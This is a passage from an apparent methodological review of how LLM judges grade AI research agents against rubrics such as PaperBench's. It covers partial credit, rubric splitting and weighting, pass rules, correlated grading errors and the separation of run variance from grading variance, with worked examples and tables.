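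Some of that drop comes from how the scores are calculated. Merging two grades can remove disagreements between graders but never create one, so raw agreement had to rise or stay the same. Random guessing also gets a lower macro F1 with three grades, roughly 0.33 compared with 0.50 for two, if the grades are equally common. Rescaling both scores so that guessing gets 0 and perfect grading gets 1 shrinks the gap from 19 points to about 14. The remaining loss is probably real, because the middle grade adds a second boundary where graders can differ, usually without any definition of how much work counts as partial.

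Partial credit is meant to distinguish an agent that did most of the work from one that did none. It can also make a score steadier while lowering agreement between repeat gradings. If an agent has half met an item, a pass-or-fail judge that passes it half the time will give the same grade on 50% of repeat gradings, and the item's credit will have a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge with a middle grade might give no credit a quarter of the time, half credit half the time and full credit a quarter of the time. It would give the same grade on only 37.5% of repeat gradings, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.35 because most changes in grade would be worth half as much. Evaluators who report average scores may therefore reasonably keep a middle grade despite the lower agreement. PaperBench gets a similar effect by averaging many pass-or-fail items.

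A judge model can agree closely with humans on a scale that has a middle grade. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents' behaviour reflects, three psychologists and a judge model scored 100 records of agents at work on items worth 0, 1 or 2. They gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 items. This figure does not correct for chance, so it may be high partly because one grade was common. The most frequent disagreement was a human score of 1 and a model score of 2. If judges of research tasks also give partial work full credit, their scores will be too high.

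The numbers attached to the grades also matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test that reversed the numbering of a scale but kept the description of each level, so that the best answers received the lowest number. Once the grades were converted back, a judge that followed the descriptions would match its original grades, apart from repeat-grading noise. In all 35 pairings of judge and benchmark, the judge agreed with its original grades no better after the reversal than on an ordinary second pass, and no judge was completely unaffected. Evaluators should therefore keep a scale's numbering fixed when comparing scores over time.

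### How far to split a requirement

Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable judges will need less finely split rubrics than PaperBench's. To explore this, they tried a cheaper version of SimpleJudge. They merged the text of each branch below a chosen depth of the rubric tree into a single item, and the judge scored each merged item from 0 to 1 instead of giving a verdict on each leaf.

Merging all rubric items below depth 3 cut the cost of grading from about $66 to about $7 and left the total score close to the full rubric's. This result comes from three repeats on one submission, a replication of a reinforcement learning paper whose rubric has 361 leaves. Similar totals also don't show that the judge scored each part correctly, because errors in different branches can cancel. The team saw unsatisfactory results in other cases and calls the test preliminary.

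A larger comparison found that splitting the rubric made judges less accurate, but it did not involve research submissions. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested ways of grading school essays, chatbot responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions and logs of agents ordering DNA. The simplest method put the whole rubric into one prompt and asked for one mark. To split the rubric for the essays and chatbot responses, they had OpenAI's o4-mini break it into weighted criteria. For the biology answers and logs, the judge checked a list of required elements one at a time. The table gives the average distance from the experts' marks as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

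| Material | Form of rubric | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.8 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| School essays | Split criteria | 13.6 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| Harmful requests | Single rubric | 9.8 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 13.3 |
| Harmful requests | Split criteria | 23.5 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 25.1 | 38.7 |
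| Biology answers | Single rubric | 12.0 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 26.3 |
| Biology answers | One element at a time | 14.4 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| DNA-ordering logs | Single rubric | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| DNA-ordering logs | One element at a time | 8.6 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 8.1 |

Splitting the criteria increased error for every judge, though only negligibly for GPT-4.1 on essays. Checking elements one at a time helped only the three smaller models, and only on biology answers, where most of the differences were within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 points, but that reduction is relative to weaker baseline judges, not to split criteria.

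The study is weak evidence against PaperBench's approach. Its split criteria had to reproduce a single overall mark that experts had given each essay without adding up parts, whereas a PaperBench score is by definition a weighted sum of its items. The study also used criteria written by a model, with weights tuned on synthetic examples, and none of its judges were reasoning models.

Whether splitting a requirement into smaller items helps depends on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose a requirement has ten parts, the agent has met them all, and the judge errs on each part 5% of the time, independently. If every part must pass, the judge reaches the right verdict only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the time. A judge that considered the whole requirement at once and erred 20% of the time would do better. If the score is instead the average of the ten parts, the agent gets 95% of the credit on average,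 with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The single verdict would give 80% on average, but each score would be either zero or full credit. Averaging reduces noise in this way only if the errors don't share a cause, such as a file the judge never opened.

Splitting a rubric item can also remove context that a judge needs. An agent with limited computing power might train on half the data and still confirm the paper's main claim, yet fail every item that specifies the paper's exact settings. The tasks in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* often require such smaller experiments, so the rubrics reward faithful scaled-down versions.

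A cheaper option keeps the items separate but has the judge grade several in one prompt. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested this on research reports and coding tasks and found that it lowers both cost and accuracy. Weaker judges were also highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so using a small model to save money may add noise.

### Do overall marks follow the criteria?

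When a judge gives an overall mark as well as a mark for each criterion, the overall mark may not follow from the others. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured this with what they call schematic adherence. They fitted the equation

*o* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁ + … + β₅*f*₅ + ε,

where *o* is the overall verdict, *f*₁ to *f*₅ are the judge's own marks on five criteria, the βs are weights estimated from the data, and ε is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the marks. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two *R*² values, the share of the variance in overall verdicts that the criteria explain.

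Their judges compared pairs of chatbot answers to 500 difficult questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict that the criteria leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

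These figures probably overstate how often judges ignored the rubric. The prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question, and an equation with fixed weights cannot explain these legitimate adjustments. The judges are also old models, and their task was very different from grading research.

Feuer and colleagues also found that the marks on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. The judges may have scored all five criteria from one general impression. In that case, a rubric with five criteria provides little more information than a single question, and its breakdown of strengths and weaknesses means little.

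PaperBench avoids the first problem because its judge never gives an overall mark. The merged version of SimpleJudge partly reintroduces it, since the judge marks a whole branch without showing how each requirement contributed. Grading items one at a time should also make a general impression less likely to affect them all, although a judge that reads the same persuasive README for every item could still form one.

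### Who writes the items

Engineers wrote PaperBench's rubrics by hand with the papers' authors, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. They also tried having models such as o1 write complete rubrics, but the results were unreliable and so complex that they were hard to review. That was in early 2025, and newer models are probably better at writing rubrics.

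The 2026 benchmarks rely more on models to write rubrics. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientists made 112 edits to an AI agent's drafts, about seven per research direction. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well AI systems write up existing research, used GPT-5.4 to draft rubrics from the original papers, and the benchmark's researchers then corrected them. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* uses a rubric generator to write the judge's rubric for each replication task. The model being trained never sees this rubric, so that it learns to replicate papers well instead of satisfying particular items.

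The number of edits is weak evidence of a draft's quality. A scientist may make few edits because the draft is good, or because they accepted its framing without noticing what was missing. *ResearchRubrics* had people write every item from scratch to avoid this anchoring. Lee and colleagues reduced the risk by collecting the scientists' conditions before the agent wrote anything.

Most direct comparisons between human and model rubrics come from areas other than research replication. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges used no rubric, a self-generated rubric or a human-written one. Accuracy was in the high 50s (percent) for the best set-up with self-generated rubrics and about 85% with human rubrics. The benchmark treats human rubrics as an upper limit on what a rubric can contribute, so the gap may be smaller where the human writers know less about the right answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared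 generated rubrics with human ones, including those from *ResearchRubrics*, and found that models may capture the general intent but miss the detailed structure.

Models often leave expected values out of the rubrics they write. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a system for grading financial research agents, generated rubrics for three benchmarks and compared them with rubrics written by experts. It reproduced an expert's criterion together with its expected value 61%, 41% and 81% of the time, while the best simpler method reached 33%, 33% and 46%. When the value did not have to match, the simpler methods covered between 47% and 95% of the criteria. One of them, Qworld, covered more criteria than FinAutoRubric by this looser measure, but its ranking of the answers agreed least with the experts' ranking on all three benchmarks. Scientists who edit a model's draft should therefore pay particular attention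 to numbers and tolerances.

Having a model polish human-written items can also do harm. When a model expanded the *ResearchRubrics* criteria with qualifiers and examples, pass-or-fail agreement between judges and humans fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is not much better than guessing. *ResearchRubrics* attributes the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. Anyone approving a model's rewording should compare it with the original requirement, because a longer, more specific item may no longer test the same thing.

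## Rubric weights and pass rules

After the judge grades every item, a formula combines the verdicts into a score or a pass/fail result. The formula determines how much one wrong verdict affects that result. In a rubric of 2,000 equally weighted items, one wrong verdict changes the score by 0.05 points out of 100. On a heavily weighted item, it can change the score by more than 30 points. If every item must pass, it can fail the whole submission.

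### Effective weight

In a tree-shaped rubric like PaperBench's, the writers weight each node only against its siblings, so an item with weight 1 in one branch may count for far more than an item with weight 3 in another. An item's effective weight is the share of the total score that it controls. To find it, follow the path from the top of the tree down to the item, divide each node's weight by the total weight of that node and its siblings, and multiply the results:

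*W* = (*w*₁/*S*₁) × (*w*₂/*S*₂) × … × (*w*ₖ/*S*ₖ),

where *w* is the weight of the node at each level and *S* is the total for its group of siblings. The effective weights of all items add up to 1, and a submission's score is the sum of the effective weights of the items the judge passes.

Suppose branch A has weight 3 and two equally weighted items, while branch B has weight 1 and thirty.

| Item | Calculation | Effective weight |
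|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 items in A | 3/4 × 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Each of the 30 items in B | 1/4 × 1/30 | 0.8% |

One item in A counts for as much as 45 items in B, which is more than B contains. Nobody had to choose that ratio, because it follows from a 3-to-1 weight and how finely the writers split each branch.

Small changes in the weights can also have large effects on the score. An agent that meets both A items and nothing else scores 75, but would score 67 if A's weight were 2. Two experts could easily disagree by that much about a branch's importance.

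PaperBench averages an agent's scores over its 20 papers, so each paper counts for 5% of the result, whether its rubric has 69 items or 1,963. An average item in the smallest rubric therefore counts for about 28 times as much of the benchmark score as an average item in the largest.

### How weights change the noise

If the judge passes item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on one grading, the verdict has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Multiplying a verdict by its weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so if the verdicts are independent, the score has a variance of

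Σ *W*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The squares mean that a few heavy items can produce nearly all of the noise. A useful summary is the effective number of items,

*n*ₑ = 1 / Σ *W*ᵢ²,

which is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same noise if every item had the same *p*. For 32 equal items it is 32. In the example, the sum of the squared weights is 2 × 0.375² + 30 × 0.0083², or about 0.283, so the 32 items behave like 3.5.

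With *p* = 0.9 throughout, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.09 × 0.283), or 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights and the same judge, it would be 0.05, about a third as large.

The two items in A account for 99% of that variance. An expert could remove almost all of the repeat-grading noise by checking just those two verdicts, which would take at most half an hour at PaperBench's limit of 15 minutes per item. Evaluators with little money for human graders should therefore spend it on checking the items with the largest effective weights.

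A score can have little noise even when the effective number is low. If the two A items are clear enough to pass 99% of the time and every B item passes half the time, the standard deviation is less than 0.06. The effective number depends only on the rubric, so the rubric's writers can calculate it before any agent attempts the task and then word the heavy items with particular care. Starace and colleagues list the number of leaves in each of their rubrics, but the effective numbers would be a better guide to the likely noise.

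### Errors that occur together

The formula above assumes that the judge's errors on different items are unrelated. If they are not, the variance gains a second term:

Σ *W*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + Σ *W*ᵢ*W*ⱼ cov(*i*, *j*),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items, and cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of their verdicts. It is positive when the judge tends to pass both items or fail both.

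Items in one branch are usually about the same piece of work, so the judge relies on the same evidence for all of them. Suppose a submission sets its learning rate in a configuration file and a later script overrides it. A judge that misses the override can misjudge every item about the experiments that use that setting. PaperBench's SimpleJudge grades each item in a separate prompt, which keeps the reasoning separate, but a misleading line in a log or README can still cause an error in every prompt that includes it.

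If all thirty B items in the example depend on one log file that the judge reads correctly 90% of the time, branch B alone contributes a standard deviation of 7.5 points out of 100. If the thirty verdicts were independent, it would contribute 1.4 points.

When every item has the same *p* and every pair of verdicts has the same correlation ρ, the variance simplifies to

*p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*ₑ].

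The table gives the standard deviation in points out of 100 for *p* = 0.9.

| Correlation between any two verdicts | 32 equal items | Weights from the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.2 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 24.0 |

A correlation of 0.2 between items is enough to remove most of the advantage of equal weights. At that correlation, even a score from an unlimited number of equally weighted items would be no steadier than one from five independent items.

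The size of this correlation in PaperBench is unknown. An evaluator could estimate it by grading one submission several times and comparing the variance of the total scores with the first sum in the formula. Any excess variance beyond what chance would produce comes from verdicts that change together.

### Reasons for each weighting

Evaluation designers usually weight rubric items equally, by importance, or by difficulty, or they avoid choosing weights by publishing a separate score for each type of item.

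PaperBench weights rubric items by importance, not difficulty of implementation, to reward agents that put a paper's main contributions first. A paper's authors are well placed to judge importance, but their weights are still opinions, and an equally valid rubric could have different ones. Authors may also overrate the parts that took them the most work.

Equal weighting avoids these opinions, and it gives the least noise for independent verdicts with the same *p*. But it also gives more weight to whatever the rubric covers in more detail. PaperBench's largest rubric, for the paper on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), is an extreme example.

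| Item type in the PINN rubric | Number of items | Share of the score if every item counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 126 | 6.4% |
| Execution | 1,815 | 92.5% |
| Result Match | 22 | 1.1% |

With flat weights, a submission that wrote all the code correctly but never ran it would score 6.4%. One that ran everything but matched none of the paper's results would score 98.9%. The score would mostly measure whether the agent had launched many experiments.

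The real weights must be quite different from flat weights. In one run, GPT-4o scored 11.2% on this paper, even though it averaged only 0.1% on Execution items and zero on Result Match items across the benchmark. Under flat weights, even perfect code would have earned it less than that.

With flat weights, the score would also measure different things on different papers. Code Development makes up 95% of the rubric items for a paper on forecasting which examples a language model forgets, while Result Match makes up 41% of the items for a paper on adapting image generators to small datasets. An average over the 20 papers would mix a test of launching experiments with a test of writing code.

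Weighting by difficulty can make sense when the evaluator wants to know how much skilled human work an agent could replace, since easy steps save little time. But weights based on how often agents fail each item depend on which agents were sampled, and they will be out of date when the next models arrive. They also reward overcoming incidental obstacles, such as installing an old simulator, as much as scientific insight.

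Items that are hard for agents can be easy to grade. In 2025, agents scored close to zero on Result Match items, but PaperBench's judge graded those items most accurately. Giving them more weight would have based scores on more reliable verdicts, although so few items passed that the scores could hardly have distinguished one agent from another. This would be much less of a problem with scores around 90, which Qwen reported in 2026.

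Publishing results by item type lets readers apply their own weights. Starace and colleagues did this, and their results show that the choice of weights can change which agent scores higher. Both agents compared below used the benchmark's main set-up.

| Agent | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

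Claude led clearly overall, but o1 scored higher on Execution. If Execution items had 92.5% of the weight, as they would in the PINN rubric if all items were weighted equally, o1 would lead by about 6.5 to 3.9. Claude stays ahead as long as Execution has less than about 80% of the weight, so its lead was fairly safe under any sensible weighting.

### Do better weights give better scores?

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with eight alternatives on six benchmarks. Each benchmark case has a request, two answers and a label for the better answer. A judge checked both answers against a list of criteria, and the answer with the higher weighted score counted as the judge's choice. Every weighting scheme used the same verdicts, so only the weights differed.

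Equal weights caused two typical scoring errors. In one case, an answer that named the wrong capital of France outscored the correct answer because it had a heading and a friendly closing line. In another, three overlapping criteria credited an answer three times for the same recommendation.

The size of the improvement depended on how Yang and colleagues obtained the weights.

| Source of the weights | Change in accuracy compared with equal weights |
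|---|---|
| A language model assigns all the weights at once | −0.9 to +0.8 points |
| Correlated criteria get less weight | +0.9 to +2.7 points |
| A language model compares the criteria in pairs | +1.3 to +4.2 points |

The team's own pairwise method has a model judge which of two criteria matters more, then judge again with the order reversed. If both answers agree, the more important criterion gets a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and an eigenvector calculation turns all the comparisons into one consistent set of weights. The team tuned that multiple for each benchmark, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, though it performed well on average at other settings.

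These gains are small and come from chatbot answers and short reports. Comparing every item with every other would also be impractical for a research rubric, since a single round on the PINN rubric's 1,963 items would require nearly four million questions. A tree avoids this problem because only siblings need comparing. The result for correlated criteria is more relevant to research rubrics, where one coding mistake can fail items in several branches. Giving correlated items less weight would limit how much credit a submission loses for the same mistake.

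### Do rankings survive a change of weights?

If one agent passes every item that another passes, no choice of weights can rank it below the other. The same holds for the branches at the top of a tree when one agent scores at least as high in every branch. Changing the weights can therefore reverse a ranking only when each agent does better than the other on at least one of the items or branches being reweighted.

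Several teams have re-weighted existing verdicts to see how the scores change. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of agents that write financial research reports, with 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints grouped under 921 analytical questions. Its score first averages the checkpoints within each question, so a question with more checkpoints gains no extra weight. The team gave double weight to questions that only a minority of expert reports address, which they consider more insightful, and chose this weighting before seeing any agent's results.

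Changing the weights of the two kinds of question left the same agent first among the ten tested, but reversed the order of between one and six of the 45 pairs of agents. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. Using only the common questions reversed nine pairs and produced a new winner. Replacing the judge reversed about three pairs (τ = 0.87), so the choice of weights mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

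*DRBench Pro* (2026) found greater stability in the ranking of 16 agents that write professional research reports. Its depth score uses a parameter to balance credit for covering a point directly against credit for covering the points below it in a tree. Lowering this parameter from 0.25 to 0.10 reversed the order of five of the 120 pairs of agents, but only two of those pairs were more than half a percentage point apart both before and after the change. Raising it to 0.40 reversed one such pair.

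*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compared student essays with essays by four language models, using a Korean writing rubric of 16 equally weighted criteria. When the rubric's broad dimensions were weighted equally instead, Solar and Llama 3.1 swapped ranks, but all four models still scored above the students.

In these studies, large score gaps survive re-weighting, but close neighbours in the ranking may swap places. None of the studies used a rubric for replicating papers or doing original research, and their weight changes were mostly mild. Re-weighting could have a larger effect on a research rubric, where a few items may determine most of the score.

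An evaluator who has kept the verdicts can check how much the ranking depends on the weights without any new grading. This involves multiplying every node's weight by a random factor, for example between one half and two, recalculating all the agents' scores, and repeating the process a thousand times. The share of repetitions in which two agents change places shows how much their order depends on the weights. A few extreme weightings are also worth testing, such as equal weights for all items, equal weights for siblings, and each item type by itself. If the leading agent stays first in nearly all of these rescorings, the weights are not the reason for its lead.

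### Averages and pass rules

A pass rule determines whether a submission is acceptable as a whole, which an average doesn't show because it measures how much of the work the agent did. A paper with sound methods and one invented result might score 98% on average, but the invented result would make it unpublishable.

If every item must pass, the weights no longer matter, because failing any one item fails the submission. Small error rates then add up, as they did for the 40-item gate earlier. If a submission meets all 50 items in a rubric and the judge passes each one 99% of the time, the submission passes only 61% of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, the judge would have to be right on each item about 99.8% of the time.

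Errors that occur together make an average noisier, but they raise this submission's chance of passing when every item must pass. If the judge's mistakes all came from one misread file, so that the 50 items either all passed or all failed, the submission would pass 99% of the time instead of 61%.

A tolerant rule, such as requiring 90% of the items, changes which submissions have uncertain results. The next table assumes a 50-item rubric and a judge that fails 1% of met items and passes 10% of unmet ones, with independent errors.

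| Items the submission really meets | Chance of passing if all 50 must pass | Chance of passing if 45 must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | over 99% |
| 48 | 0.6% | over 99% |
| 45 | almost 0 | 76% |
| 44 | almost 0 | 33% |
| 40 | almost 0 | 0.1% |

The strict rule almost never passes a flawed submission, but it rejects many flawless ones. The tolerant rule grades very good and poor submissions reliably, but its results for those near the threshold are close to random. Its 10% allowance can also excuse a failure on any item, including one that checks for fabricated results. A compromise is to require every critical item to pass and set a threshold for the rest.

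A pass rule can also hide differences between agents. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had human experts grade three agents on 70 consulting tasks. A response was acceptable if it had no zeros on five criteria, averaged at least 2.5 out of 3 on them, and passed at least 80% of a list of factual checks.

| Agent | Acceptable responses | Average score out of 100 |
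|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 15.7% | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 12.9% | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9% | 38.5 |

The three agents had 11, 9 and 9 responses accepted out of 70 each, which is too close to distinguish them, but o3's average score was almost 23 points higher than Claude's. A zero on any criterion set a response's whole score to zero. This happened to 41.4% of Claude's responses and 10.0% of o3's, so the rule probably accounts for much of the gap.

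Asthana and colleagues also report that four other weightings changed the averages by less than a point and left the agents in the same order. But they give that order as Claude first and o3 last, the reverse of their main results. Until they explain the discrepancy, this check is poor evidence that the ranking is robust.

### The strict and 90% rules in Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues report both item pass rates and results for three gates. They took their rubric format from PaperBench, but they weight every question equally when calculating item pass rates. An item passes only if it receives the highest available rating, so partly finished work earns no credit. They report a strict version of the gates and an "almost" version, which requires passing at least 90% of a gate's items.

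The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed each gate. The first figure in each pair is for the strict rule and the second is for the 90% rule.

| Agent | Direction-specific items passed | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
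| Claude Fable 5 | 71.0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.9% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.3% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The benchmark's main metric counts only submissions that pass all three strict gates, so all nine agents score zero on it, though their item pass rates differ widely.

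The two rules can also rank models differently. Under the strict integrity rule, six of GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions passed and four of Claude Opus 5.5's did, but under the 90% rule both models had nine passes. Five of Claude's submissions therefore failed some integrity items, but no more than a tenth of them. Whether those five were nearly honest depends on which items they failed, which the count doesn't show.

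Only one of the 135 submissions passed the completeness gate, and 128 had inadequate files or records. The required records include a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs and training logs for each random seed. Requiring these records is reasonable because nobody can check the results without them, but the gate fails a submission that lacks one log just as it fails one with no working code.

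Judge error is unlikely to explain why no submission passed all three strict gates. Lee and colleagues report the 90% results for each gate separately, but their table shows that at most eight submissions could have met 90% of the items on all three (four by Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by Sol). The other 127 or more failed over a tenth of the items on at least one gate. The 12 submissions that came within 10% of the scientists' bar for sufficiency each fell short on at least one item, after a vote over four gradings. A few wrong verdicts could have cost one of the eight or fewer submissions its pass, but could hardly have changed the result for the rest.

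## How grading noise combines with variation between agent runs

A benchmark result averages scores from many submissions, so its error depends on both the judge and how much the agent's work varies between runs. Extra grading passes reduce only the judge's part of that error, so evaluators need to know how much each source contributes.

### A model of the score

Suppose an evaluator tests one agent on *P* papers, with *R* runs per paper and *K* grading passes per submission. A simple model treats each score as a sum:

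score = agent's average + judge's bias + paper effect + run effect + grading-pass effect.

The paper effect is how much easier or harder than average a paper is for this agent. The run effect is how much better or worse than usual one attempt at that paper went, and the grading-pass effect is how far one pass departs from the judge's average for that submission. If these effects are independent, with variances V_paper, V_run and V_grade, the average of all the scores has a variance of

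V_paper/*P* + V_run/(*PR*) + V_grade/(*PRK*).

Averaging divides the variance from each source by the number of separate draws from that source. Twenty papers with three runs each and four grading passes per run produce 240 scores, but only 60 different runs and 20 different papers. Even an unlimited number of grading passes would not reduce the variance that comes from differences between papers or between runs.

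The first term applies only if the papers are treated as a sample from a larger population. It is needed to estimate how well an agent replicates machine learning papers in general, rather than only these 20.

The judge's bias is the same in every score, so it does not appear in the formula, and adding papers, runs or passes will not reduce it. The formula describes only how much the result would change if somebody repeated the evaluation with the same judge.

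The model simplifies in several ways. Some papers produce much more variable runs than others, and a judge is probably noisier on half-finished work than on an empty folder. If PaperBench's evaluators re-execute each submission only once, V_run includes any luck in that execution. The last term assumes that the evaluator averages the passes, and taking a vote instead would reduce the noise by a different amount.

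### Separating run variance from grading variance

When a judge grades every run once, the variance in scores between runs of the same paper estimates V_run + V_grade. More runs make this estimate more precise but don't separate the two terms. To separate them, the evaluator has to grade the same submission more than once. The run is then fixed, so any change in score must come from the judge.

The following invented data set has three papers, two runs per paper and two passes per run.

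| Paper | Run | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Average of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 22 | 26 | 24 |
| A | 2 | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| B | 1 | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| B | 2 | 41 | 45 | 43 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 17 | 13 | 15 |

The calculation starts with the passes and works outwards.

1. **Grading variance.** The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. The two passes differ by 4, 2, 2, 4, 2 and 4 points, which gives variances of 8, 2, 2, 8, 2 and 8. Their average is 5, so V_grade = 5.
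2. **Run variance.** The run averages differ by 10 points on paper A, 8 on B and 2 on C, which gives variances of 50, 32 and 2, or 28 on average. Each run average still contains half of the grading variance, because it comes from two passes. Therefore V_run = 28 − 5/2 = 25.5.
3. **Paper variance.** The three papers average 29, 47 and 14, and these averages have a variance of 273. Each contains half of the 28 from the previous step, because it comes from two runs. Therefore V_paper = 273 − 28/2 = 259.

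The standard deviation of scores is about 16 points between papers, 5 between runs of the same paper, and 2.2 between grading passes over the same run. The overall average is 30. Its standard error is √(273/3), or 9.5 points, as an estimate for papers in general, and √(28/6), or 2.2 points, for these three papers alone. Treating the 12 scores as independent would give a standard error of 4.2 points, which is too small for papers in general and too large for these three.

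With little data, the subtraction in the second step can give a negative variance, which is impossible. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, repeated full runs three times for two models, and separately had the judge grade a fixed set of runs three times. For Kimi 2.6, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.70 points across new runs and 0.79 across new gradings of the same runs. The new runs should vary at least as much as the regradings, because they also include grading noise, but subtracting the variances gives V_run = 0.49 − 0.62 = −0.13.

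Such an estimate means that there were too few data, though evaluators usually replace it with zero. If the errors are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 0.70 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 4.4. Regrading many submissions twice gives a much better estimate of V_grade than regrading one submission many times, and it averages over submissions that are easier or harder to grade.

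### PaperBench's runs

Starace and colleagues published the score of every run for each agent and paper. They warn that most agents' results vary a great deal on the same paper and advise others to use several runs. They do not describe grading any run more than once, so the differences between the scores combine variation between runs with grading noise.

The spread between o1's runs in the main set-up differed widely by paper. Its three runs scored 44.8, 22.9 and 9.8 on a paper about adapting image classifiers to new tasks, but 6.0, 5.7 and 5.6 on one about steering language models. Averaged over the 20 papers, the variance between o1's runs was 53 squared points, which is a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and its overall score was 13.2. The step-by-step set-up raised o1's score to 24.4 but had the same standard deviation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's standard deviation in the main set-up was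 6.6.

Three of the 20 papers produced 59% of o1's variance in the main set-up. On five others, the scores from the three runs had a standard deviation of less than two points. This spread includes the judge's noise, so the judge probably graded these submissions quite consistently, although most contained little that could earn credit.

Three of o1's 60 runs scored exactly zero. On a paper about how training makes language models less toxic, for example, the runs scored 0, 13.2 and 23.1. Ordinary judge noise is unlikely to make every item fail in a submission that met a tenth or more of the rubric, so the zeros probably come from runs that went wrong. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyzes such cases with a two-part hurdle model. The first part measures how consistently an agent makes a genuine attempt, meaning one that beats a trivial score by a set margin. The second measures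 how much scores vary among genuine attempts. On PaperBench, variation in the first part would come almost entirely from the runs, so any search for judge noise should concentrate on the second.

Some of the published standard errors do not match the published runs. For the image-classifier paper, Starace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recomputed from the runs, it is 0.102 when the sum of squared deviations is divided by *n* − 1, the usual method for a sample, and 0.083 when divided by *n*. With three runs, dividing by *n* makes a standard error 18% too small.

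The discrepancies in the overall scores are larger. The next table shows each numbered run's average over the 20 papers and the standard error calculated from the three averages, with a divisor of *n* − 1.

| Agent | Average of each run | Overall average | Standard error, recomputed | Standard error, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, main set-up | 15.0, 11.5, 13.3 | 13.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main set-up | 18.2, 21.7, 19.6 | 19.8 (published as 21.0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
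| o1, step-by-step set-up | 26.3, 24.4, 22.5 | 24.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

A different calculation supports the recomputed figure for o1 in the main set-up. A standard deviation of 7.3 points between runs, divided by the square root of 60 runs, gives 0.9. Dividing by *n* explains Claude's published 0.8 but not o1's 0.3, which would also have been 0.8 by that method. The 0.3 may be a misprint, but the 2025 preprint doesn't explain it, or why Claude's published average is 1.2 points higher than the average of its runs. These differences do not change which agent scored higher, but a reader who relied on the published error would think o1's score was about three times as precise as it was.

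None of these errors accounts for the choice of papers. In the main set-up, o1's average scores on the 20 papers have a variance of 59 squared points. Runs and grading account for 53/3, or about 18, which leaves 41 for V_paper. The score of 13.2 therefore has a standard error of about 1.7 points as an estimate of how o1 would do on similar papers. Unlimited runs on the same 20 papers would reduce it only to 1.4.

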